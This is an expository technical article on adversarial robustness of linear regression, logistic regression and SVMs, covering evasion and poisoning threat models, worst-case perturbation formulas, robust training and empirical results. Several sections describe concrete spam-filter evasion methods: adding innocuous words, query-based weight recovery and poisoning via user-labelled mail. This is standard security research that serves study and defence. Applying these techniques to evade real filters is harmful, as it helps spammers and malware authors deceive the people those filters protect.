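# Adversarial robustness of linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines

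## Linear models and the two places an adversary can act

Linear regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are standard methods that learn from examples to predict from a weighted sum of an input's measured properties. Their adversarial robustness is the degree to which they keep working when someone deliberately interferes with them. An adversary can do this at two points. A test-time attack, or evasion, changes an input after training so that the model errs on it. A training-time attack, or poisoning, adds, changes, relabels or removes training examples so that the fitted model errs. Because these models use weighted sums, much of the damage can be calculated with an exact formula, which is rarely possible for deep neural networks.

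### One score, three losses

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), its features. A linear model has one weight per feature, collected in w, and an offset b. Its score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Linear regression uses the score directly as its prediction of a number, such as a house price. Logistic regression and the SVM are classifiers that use the sign of the score to sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Logistic regression also turns the score into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))) that the input belongs to class +1. The product y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right.

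Training chooses w and b to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how bad one prediction is. Each method has its own loss. The right-hand columns give the value of each loss at a comfortable margin, a narrow one and a wrong one. All labels are ±1.

| Learner | Loss on one example | Margin 2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression (squared loss) | (y − (w·x + b))² | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
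| Logistic regression (logistic loss) | log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| SVM (hinge loss) | max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so examples well on the correct side of the boundary don't affect the SVM's weights. The logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The squared loss penalises any distance between score and label, even when the score is on the correct side. It grows with the square of the error, so a training example with an error of 10 contributes a hundred times as much loss as one with an error of 1.

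A model with many weights and few examples can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training set and then predicts badly on new data. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights. Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the training loss, and the lasso adds λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso tends to drive some weights to exactly zero, so it also selects features. The SVM objective normally includes the ridge penalty, as it does in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A point with margin 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the decision boundary, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w, so smaller weights mean a wider strip between the classes. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, but an SVM can also have a curved one if it uses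 a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs.

All three losses are convex in w and b, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so standard algorithms reliably find the best weights, and an analyst can reason about the fitted model without asking where the search stopped.

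### Norms, dual norms, bias and variance

A norm measures the size of a vector. For w = (3, −4), the Euclidean norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, the sum of absolute values is 7, and the max norm, the largest absolute entry, is 4.

Every norm has a dual norm, whose value at w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. If δ is an attacker's change to an input, the dual norm of w is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. For example, let w = (3, −4). If the max norm limits δ, each entry can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The best choice is then δ = (1, −1), which gives 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the Euclidean norm limits δ, the best choice points along w, with δ = (0.6, −0.8). This gives 5, the Euclidean norm of w, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the absolute entries of δ can sum to at most 1, the best choice puts the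 whole change on the weight with the larger absolute value, so δ = (0, −1) gives 4, the max norm of w.

Bias and variance describe how an estimate errs on ordinary data. Fitting a model separately to many training sets from the same source produces a range of estimates. The bias is the difference between their mean and the true value, and the variance is their average squared distance from that mean. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

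Shrinking an estimate increases its bias but reduces its variance. Suppose the true value is 1 and a sample mean estimates it with no bias and a variance of 0.1. Multiplying the sample mean by 0.9 raises the squared bias to 0.01 and lowers the variance to 0.081, so the expected squared error falls from 0.1 to 0.091. With ten times as much data, the variance of the sample mean is only 0.01, and the same shrinkage raises the error from 0.01 to 0.0181. Ridge regression makes the same kind of trade with its weights, and whether this reduces the error also depends on the amount of data.

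### Two attacks on a spam filter

Suppose a spam filter has one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and classifies a message as spam if its score is positive. Training has produced weights of +2 for "free", +1.5 for "prize", −1.5 for "meeting" and −1.5 for "agenda", with an offset of −1. A message containing "free" and "prize" scores 2.5, and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds a closing line with "meeting" and "agenda", the score drops to −0.5, and the message reaches the inbox. This is a test-time attack because the spammer changed the message but not the weights.

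The training-time attack is possible because filters learn from mail that users have received and sorted. Anyone who can send mail can therefore add examples to the training set. The spammer sends junk full of words common in office mail, such as "meeting" and "agenda". Recipients correctly mark it as spam, and at the next retraining the weights of those words go up. Real invitations then start landing in the spam folder. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, because the users supply them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, describes such an attack, which Nelson and colleagues designed in 2008 against a Bayesian spam filter.

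The two examples also differ in what the spammer gains. In computer security, slipping one message past a working filter is called an integrity violation, while making the filter raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it is called an availability violation. Poisoning can serve either purpose, since a spammer could also design the corrupted examples to get one particular message through.

### What the attacker knows and may change

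*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the fitted weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real spammers do, but the assumption gives a worst case, and a defence that holds against such an attacker does not depend on secrecy. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of learner, collects similar data, trains a substitute model and attacks it, hoping the attack also works on the real one. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the output. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker needs some idea of which edits affect a filter's features to probe it usefully.

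An attacker who sees only a linear model's outputs can still learn its relative weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and who can submit further queries. When the features are continuous, the attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the other message until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature finds an input almost on the decision boundary. From there the attacker moves along each remaining feature in turn until the verdict flips again, and the distance travelled gives that feature's weight relative to the first feature's. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

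Features that are either present or absent, like words, are harder for the attacker. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the classification is NP-complete. The attacker doesn't need to know this, however. If all edits count equally, the attacker can use polynomially many queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of edits. Cruder methods also work. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites an earlier result in which a fairly small number of easily identified words let about half of the blocked spam through.

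Test-time models usually limit the attacker to a perturbation set, which contains all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. The norm determines how the attacker can distribute the change across features. The max norm lets every feature shift by up to ε, while the sum of absolute values limits the total change to ε but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few features. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the earliest model of a spammer, instead assigns a cost to each feature change. The spammer edits a message only if the lowest-cost edit that evades the filter costs less than getting through is worth. Unlike a radius, this accounts for the sales a spammer loses by rewriting the pitch beyond recognition.

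The central quantity at training time is the contamination rate, the fraction of training examples the adversary controls. Adversaries with the same rate can still differ in power. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts an adversary who can only add points with a stronger one who sees the whole sample first and can also alter or remove points. A spammer who mails junk to strangers is an example of the weaker kind, and an insider with write access to the training database is an example of the stronger.

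### The two problems in symbols

A learner who expects test-time attacks can prepare for them by solving a min-max problem:

minimise over w, b: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b, yᵢ).

Adversarial training picks the weights that minimize the average training loss when an imagined attacker makes the allowed change to each example that raises its loss most. The training set itself is clean, and its examples stand in for the inputs that a real attacker will alter later. The standard risk is the expected loss on unaltered test data, and the adversarial risk is the expected loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every test input. The adversarial risk is never smaller than the standard risk, because the attacker can always leave an input alone.

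Poisoning reverses the order of moves. The attacker chooses a set of bad examples P, and training responds:

maximise over P: loss of w*(P) on clean data, where w*(P) minimises the training loss on the original examples together with P.

Biggio and Roli give this two-level form for poisoning in general. Poisoning requires more computation from the attacker than a test-time attack, because judging any candidate P means working out what model retraining on it would produce. At test time the weights are fixed, so the attacker only has to search over one input.

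### Two lineages

Statisticians studied corrupted data long before security researchers did. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions with recognising how badly some conventional procedures react to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey was concerned above all with departures too slight to detect. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, turned this concern into a model in which the data come from (1 − η)Φ + ηH, where Φ is the normal distribution the analyst assumes, H is an unknown contaminating distribution and η is the contamination rate. The sample mean, which is what least squares gives when there is only an average to estimate, does poorly under this model. If 1% of the observations have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the variance of the mean roughly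 doubles (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99). Huber proposed minimising a function of the errors that grows more slowly than their square.

Huber developed his model for gross errors, but the contaminating distribution H can be anything, including one chosen by an adversary, so the model also covers poisoning. The same theory produced the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), linear regression under Huber's model is now well understood both statistically and computationally. If the contamination rate stays above some fixed positive level, no estimator converges to the true coefficients, however much data is collected.

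Security research on these models starts with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which treated spam filtering as a game in which the classifier predicts the spammer's best response. In their experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed an ordinary one. They used naive Bayes, which is also a linear classifier because it adds up one log-odds term per word. They assumed that each side knows everything about the other, which Lowd and Meek rejected as unrealistic in 2005.

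Nonlinear models can also be evaded, although researchers hoped for some years that they would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against an SVM with a nonlinear kernel. But that strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues soon evaded nonlinear SVMs and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score. The field received widespread attention after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to images fool deep networks. Biggio and Roli rightly complain that many later papers date the whole field from that discovery, since the work on linear filters came earlier.

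### Why linear models still matter

Linear models remain in use because they are simple, need little compute to train and are easy to interpret. Suya and colleagues list malware detection, recommendation systems and training under differential privacy (a guarantee that limits what a model reveals about any one person's data) as areas where linear models compete with more complex methods. They also note that in 2023 Amazon's SageMaker platform offered linear models for tabular data and, for images, linear models on top of pretrained feature extractors. For images, a large network turns each image into a list of numbers, and only the final linear step learns the new task. Linear models are also of theoretical interest because, as Suya and colleagues argue, poisoning is still poorly understood even for the simplest of them, despite extensive experiments.

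When a linear model is trained on features from a pretrained network, the attacker changes the image, but the model receives only the features. Biggio and Roli describe a test on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, in which a linear SVM recognised 28 kinds of object from a deep network's features. When the attack perturbed the image more strongly, its features became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the picture still looked nothing like the target object. No choice of w and b can separate inputs whose features coincide, so a guarantee for the linear step covers changes to the features but gives little assurance against changes to the pixels. Biggio and Roli conclude that the fix has to be made in the deeper layers of the network.

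## The worst perturbation of a linear prediction

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear model can calculate the most damaging perturbation without a search. The defender can use the same calculation to find exactly how bad the worst case is.

### The largest possible drop in the margin

Adding δ to an input x turns its margin into

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Only the last term depends on δ. Within radius 1 its largest value is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, so within radius ε the largest value of w·δ is ε‖w‖∗. The smallest is −ε‖w‖∗, because −δ has the same norm as δ. The attacker can therefore bring y(w·δ) down to −ε‖w‖∗ whichever label the input has, and no lower:

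lowest margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗.

If the perturbation's max norm can be at most ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst perturbation is δ = −yε sign(w). Every feature with a nonzero weight moves by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm instead, the worst perturbation is δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂, and the features with the largest absolute weights change the most.

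Neither vector depends on x, so the attacker has to calculate the perturbation only once. The same perturbation is the worst for every input labelled +1, and its negative is the worst for every input labelled −1.

The prediction flips once ε‖w‖∗ reaches the absolute score, a condition that Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state for all the usual norms. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore

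|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

With w = (3, −4) and a score of 2, the distance to the decision boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 in the Euclidean norm and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 in the max norm. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves this distance unchanged, so a large score alone doesn't show that a prediction is robust. The formula also lets us evaluate robustness with little computation. A test example stays correctly classified under every attack of radius ε if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖∗, so a sorted list of margins gives the accuracy under attack at every radius.

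The formula can be inexact for two reasons. First, if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't darken a pixel that is already black, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage. Second, computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) tested 45 linear SVMs, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Attacks within the calculated radius should never succeed, but rounding errors allowed some to. These attacks succeeded against 44 of the 45 models in one threat model, at rates of up to 23.24%, and against 11 models in a second, at rates of at most 0.16%.

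### Robust losses

The attacker can move the score s = w·x + b anywhere between s − ε‖w‖∗ and s + ε‖w‖∗. A convex loss is largest at one end of this interval, which is the end with the lower margin for the hinge and logistic losses and the end farther from the label for the squared loss. An explicit formula can therefore replace the maximum over δ in the min-max problem. The table gives the losses at the same three margins as before, with ε‖w‖∗ = 1 and labels of ±1, where m is the clean margin. Each arrow points from the clean loss to the robust loss.

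| Loss | Robust version | Margin 2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖∗) | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 2 → 3 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖∗)) | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.97 | 1.31 → 2.13 |
| Squared | (\|y − s\| + ε‖w‖∗)² | 1 → 4 | 0.25 → 2.25 | 4 → 9 |

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the squared-loss formula and a version for general convex losses. All three robust losses grow with the size of the weights, which is why robust training resembles ridge regression and the lasso. When the labels are classes, the perturbation that most increases the squared loss can make the classification safer. At a margin of 2, for example, the score already overshoots its label by 1, and the worst perturbation increases the margin to 3.

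In regression the squared loss is the natural choice, and it can give the adversarial risk in closed form. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume independent standard Gaussian features, a true linear relationship with Gaussian noise and a Euclidean attacker. The residual r is then Gaussian with mean zero and some variance s², which is also the standard risk. Expanding (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² and averaging, with √(2/π)·s as the mean of |r|, gives

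adversarial risk = s² + 2√(2/π)·s·ε‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

With s = 1 and ε‖w‖₂ = 0.5, the attack raises the risk from 1 to about 2.05. Most of the increase comes from the middle term, which appears because the attacker always pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error.

### Worst-case and random changes

Consider a classifier for 28×28 images, with 784 features and weights of average absolute size 0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 shifts the score by

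784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

If each pixel instead changes by 0.1 with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 × ‖w‖₂. If all 784 weights have absolute value 0.05, then ‖w‖₂ = 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, and the standard deviation is 0.14. Suppose logistic regression gives an image a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. A random change that lowers the score by one standard deviation reduces the probability to about 87%, while the worst-case change reduces it to 13%.

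With 784 weights of equal absolute size, the worst-case shift is √784 = 28 times the typical shift from random signs. In the worst case, all d contributions have the same sign, so their sum grows like d. With independent random signs, the typical size of the sum grows like √d. For unequal weights the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It reaches √d only when all weights have the same absolute size, and falls to 1 when only one weight is nonzero.

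The gap is similar under the Euclidean norm. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared the distance to the boundary with the length at which perturbations in random directions flip the prediction a set fraction of the time. They proved that for linear classifiers the second length exceeds the first by a factor proportional to √d. They then trained a linear SVM to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, after scaling every image to length 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, while random perturbations could reach a length of 0.97, about 12 times as long, before 1% of them flipped the prediction. A normal approximation also gives a factor of about 12, which is √d = 28 divided by 2.33, the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1%.

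Random noise is therefore a poor test of a linear model's safety from an attacker, and it becomes a worse test as the number of features grows.

### The argument from dimension

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks lie in rare pockets of the input space, which the networks' strong nonlinearity makes possible.

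"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. This limits the max norm of the perturbation, ε. If a linear model has d features and the average absolute weight is m, such a perturbation can shift the score by εmd. The limit ε does not depend on d, so for a fixed m the shift grows in proportion to the number of features. With enough features, many changes that are too small to notice add up to a large change in the score.

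Goodfellow and colleagues then extended the argument to deep networks, which designers deliberately keep close to linear to make training easier. If a network is nearly linear around an input, the gradient of its loss can be used in place of the weights. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. It gives the exact worst case for logistic regression and an approximation for deep networks, and it fooled a wide variety of them. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier and a strongly nonlinear model on attacks designed for a deep network. When the linear classifier and the deep network both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the nonlinear model and the deep network.

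The calculation for a single linear model is correct. The conclusion about dimension needs further assumptions about the weights, the data and the norm.

### Weights, data and norm

The worst shift, εmd, grows in proportion to d only if the average weight m stays the same as features are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that typical weights in a network layer shrink like 1/√d, because the standard way of setting initial weights keeps signal strength constant from layer to layer. The worst shift then grows like √d. In the example above, going from 784 to 3,136 pixels while keeping ‖w‖₂ at 1.4 halves the average weight to 0.025. The worst shift rises from 3.92 to 7.84, whereas a constant average weight would have given 15.68.

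Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raise the more basic objection that the clean score grows too. If the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same, w·x grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the clean score stays constant. They tested this with linear SVMs that separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, once at the original 28×28 pixels and once with the images enlarged to 200×200. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Raising the error to 99% took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

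A simple way to enlarge an image is to replace every pixel with a k×k block of copies. If each copy gets 1/k² of the original weight, the scores and the sum of the absolute weights stay the same, so the worst attack of a given max norm changes the score by as much as before. The Euclidean norm of the weights falls by a factor of k, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary grows by a factor of k, as does the Euclidean norm of the image. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that enlarging images this way doesn't change the fundamental limit on how robust a classifier of any kind can be.

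Whether Goodfellow or Tanay and Griffin are right about a given linear model thus depends on how fast its clean score grows compared with ε‖w‖∗. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and a model without an offset, there is an exact answer. Vilucchio and colleagues derive it for consistent attacks, which leave the true score of the input unchanged. For an attacker without that restriction, the same reasoning gives

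share of inputs whose prediction can flip = 2Φ(ε‖w‖∗/s) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is now the standard deviation of the clean score. Suppose that every feature has standard deviation 1, all weights are equal and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1. With 16 independent features, the attacker can flip 31% of predictions. With 784 independent features, the figure is 99.5%, because the clean score grows only like √d. But if the 784 features are all copies of one another, the clean score grows like d and the share is 8%, the same as for a single feature. It is also 8% if the features are independent but only one has a nonzero weight. The argument from dimension therefore works when a model spreads its weight over many features that vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image are close to the opposite case.

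The choice of norm determines which attacks count as the same size in different dimensions. At a fixed Euclidean radius and fixed ‖w‖₂, the worst shift doesn't depend on the dimension. Changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a perturbation of length 0.1√d, so a fixed radius allows less change per pixel as the number of pixels grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the Euclidean radius grow like √d, which makes the worst shift grow at the same rate under both norms. In the 784-pixel example, the matching Euclidean radius is 2.8, and the worst shift is again 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.92. Tanay and Griffin object to the max norm because it assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change across the whole image, although people see these very differently.

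The 8-bit precision argument doesn't apply to the linear experiments either. A change of 1/255 per pixel would move the score in the 784-pixel example by only 0.15. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25, about 64 times as large, on the grounds that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. That is a reasonable defence of the radius, but it relies on what people can read rather than on the original premise about what a sensor can record.

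### Linear models with and without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples despite its high dimension. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker who spreads the change evenly has to move all 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5 to reach the boundary. This turns the right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes.

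They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained again. The weights hardly changed with regularization, but without it the SVM fitted the noise images perfectly by using directions in which the ordinary images barely vary. Its weight vector became almost perpendicular to the line between the class means, and barely perceptible perturbations flipped its predictions. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Adding a large component to w along a direction in which the data hardly vary leaves the scores almost unchanged but makes ‖w‖₂ much larger, so by the distance formula the boundary moves close to the data. In one of their calculations, such a tilt changes the classification of only 0.2% of points. If the data had no variation in that direction, the same tilt would cut every distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

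The same happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization of an SVM for 3s and 7s, the angle between its weight vector and the line between the class means grew from about 4 to about 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. Preprocessing can undo the protection that regularization provides. After they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the class. The test error was only 1.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

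### What carries over to deep networks

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists linearity among the most widely accepted explanations of adversarial examples, along with the objection that some linear classifiers don't have them. Another objection is that networks aren't strictly linear between an input and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where networks switch from one linear piece to another along a line through the input. It found many switches over that distance, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear approximation is still useful, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicts a network's measured vulnerability very closely.

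Experiments on image size also give mixed results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by copying pixels. Vulnerability grew with √d after ordinary training, but strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence. This fits the theorem on enlarged images, because the added vulnerability came from ordinary training and was not an unavoidable result of the extra pixels.

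The most recent test used real detail instead of copied pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, many of them with defences. As the images grew, the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another, even for the most robust network at each size. The typical change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of about 2.4 on the first dataset and at least 4.5 or so on the second. They leave open whether the data's high-dimensional geometry or the networks' architecture is the cause. In practice, then, deep networks with larger inputs tend to be easier to attack, but the linear argument alone doesn't establish why.

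### Measured errors of attacked linear classifiers

The standard measurements all come from MNIST. Radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Classifier and task | Norm and radius | Clean error | Error under attack | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, 3 or 7 | Max norm, 0.25 | 1.6% | 99% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Softmax regression, all ten digits | Max norm, 0.25 | not given | 99.9% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
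| Linear SVM, 3 or 7, 28×28 pixels | Euclidean, 4.6 | 2.7% | 99% | Tanay and Griffin |
| Linear SVM, 3 or 7, 200×200 pixels | Euclidean, 31 | 2.7% | 99% | Tanay and Griffin |

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to several classes by giving each class its own score. Under attack, a softmax model assigned an average probability of 79.3% to its wrong answers. A deep network attacked at the same radius had a slightly lower error rate, 89.4%, but was even more confident when wrong.

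These figures show that an attack can make an accurate linear classifier almost always wrong, but the radii are large. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 7, and Tanay and Griffin chose their radii to produce 99% error. They also stress that the perturbations are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, unlike the faint noise that fools deep networks on photographs.

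How robust a linear classifier can be depends on the data. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the two classes are equally common and the model has no offset, the average distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to the error rate. An accurate linear classifier therefore can't be robust when the class means are close together, however it is trained. In their example, each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the vertical images are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by brightness, so a tiny change in brightness can make it misclassify an image. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line, which forces an attacker to alter the line. On the real 4s and 5s, an SVM with a nonlinear kernel had a test error of 0.5% and an estimated average distance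 to the boundary of 0.32, compared with 7.0% and 0.08 for the linear SVM.

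## Attackers who can change only some features

Limiting the norm of the perturbation works well for images, because a small change to every pixel leaves the picture recognisable, but it works poorly for spam and malware. A word is either in a message or not, so no message corresponds to a change of 0.1 in every feature of the earlier spam filter. A max-norm radius of 1 would let the attacker add or delete every word in the vocabulary, whereas a real spammer can add words but has to keep the offer. Similarly, someone disguising a malicious phone app can often add to it safely but can't remove the permissions it needs to work. Such attackers fully change a limited number of features, mostly by adding them.

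### Budgets and costs

A sparse perturbation set contains every change that alters at most k features. Let gᵢ be the largest drop in the margin that the attacker can cause by changing feature i alone. The score is a sum, so the drops add up, and the attacker picks the k largest:

lowest margin = y(w·x + b) − (sum of the k largest gᵢ).

For a spam message, an absent word with a negative weight has gᵢ = |wᵢ|, because the spammer can add it. A present word with a positive weight has gᵢ = wᵢ if the spammer can do without it. All other words have gᵢ = 0. The damage therefore depends on the k largest values of gᵢ, which may not belong to the words with the k largest weights. In the earlier example, "free" had the largest weight, but a spammer who must keep that word gains nothing from it. Adding "meeting" or "agenda" alone doesn't get the message through, but adding both does, so the filter withstands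 k = 1 on this message but not k = 2.

A cost-based perturbation set instead assigns a cost to each change and limits the attacker's total cost. For yes/no features, finding the lowest-cost evasion is a knapsack problem, in which each edit also has a gain and the gains must add up to the score. This problem is NP-hard in general, as Dalvi and colleagues note, but they solve it quickly by rounding the gains. If all edits cost the same, the attacker makes those with the largest gains first.

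Suppose the features are continuous and each unit of change to feature i carries a penalty aᵢ. Lowd and Meek showed that the attacker minimizes the total penalty by changing only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|/aᵢ. The smallest total penalty for evasion is the score divided by that ratio. When every aᵢ is 1, this is the earlier distance formula for an attacker with a limit on the sum of absolute changes.

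### Concentrated and spread weights

Suppose an input has 17 features with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The first feature has mean 2y and the other 16 have mean 0.5y, where y is the label. A concentrated model has a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest. A spread model has a weight of 0 on the first feature and 0.25 on each of the others. Both margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so both models classify 97.7% of clean inputs correctly. The two weight vectors also have the same Euclidean norm.

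| Attack | Drop in margin, concentrated | Drop in margin, spread | Accuracy, concentrated | Accuracy, spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| One feature, by up to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 93.3% |
| Four features, by up to 2 each | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Eight features, by up to 2 each | 2 | 4 | 50% | 2.3% |
| All features, by up to 0.5 each | 0.5 | 2 | 93.3% | 50% |

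The spread model is much safer against an attacker who can change one feature, but much less safe against one who can change every feature slightly. With changes of up to 2, it loses its advantage once the attacker can change four features. Training against a max-norm attacker tends to produce sparse weights, so it can make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who changes a single feature.

### Adding words to spam

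Dalvi and colleagues tested their game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added, so it could add up to 20 words. The ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter judges a message by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It missed 93 spam messages under attack and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

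These results overstate how well the defence works, because the simulated spammer does exactly what the filter predicts and assumes the filter is an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over many rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest classifications. The filter's performance then alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer had added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to count as harmless again.

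Lowd and Meek tried their query attack on two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other logistic regression, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the lowest possible number of word changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%, although the theory allows an excess of up to 100%. With a full dictionary, the attack needed a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression. In 16% and 28% of runs respectively, it could not start because it found no single word that changed the verdict. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the theory to any classifier that assigns a convex region to one of its two classes, and the attacker still doesn't have to learn the whole boundary.

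A spammer can also compile one list of innocuous words and add its words to every message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Logistic regression: words (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
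| Taking the first words that work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

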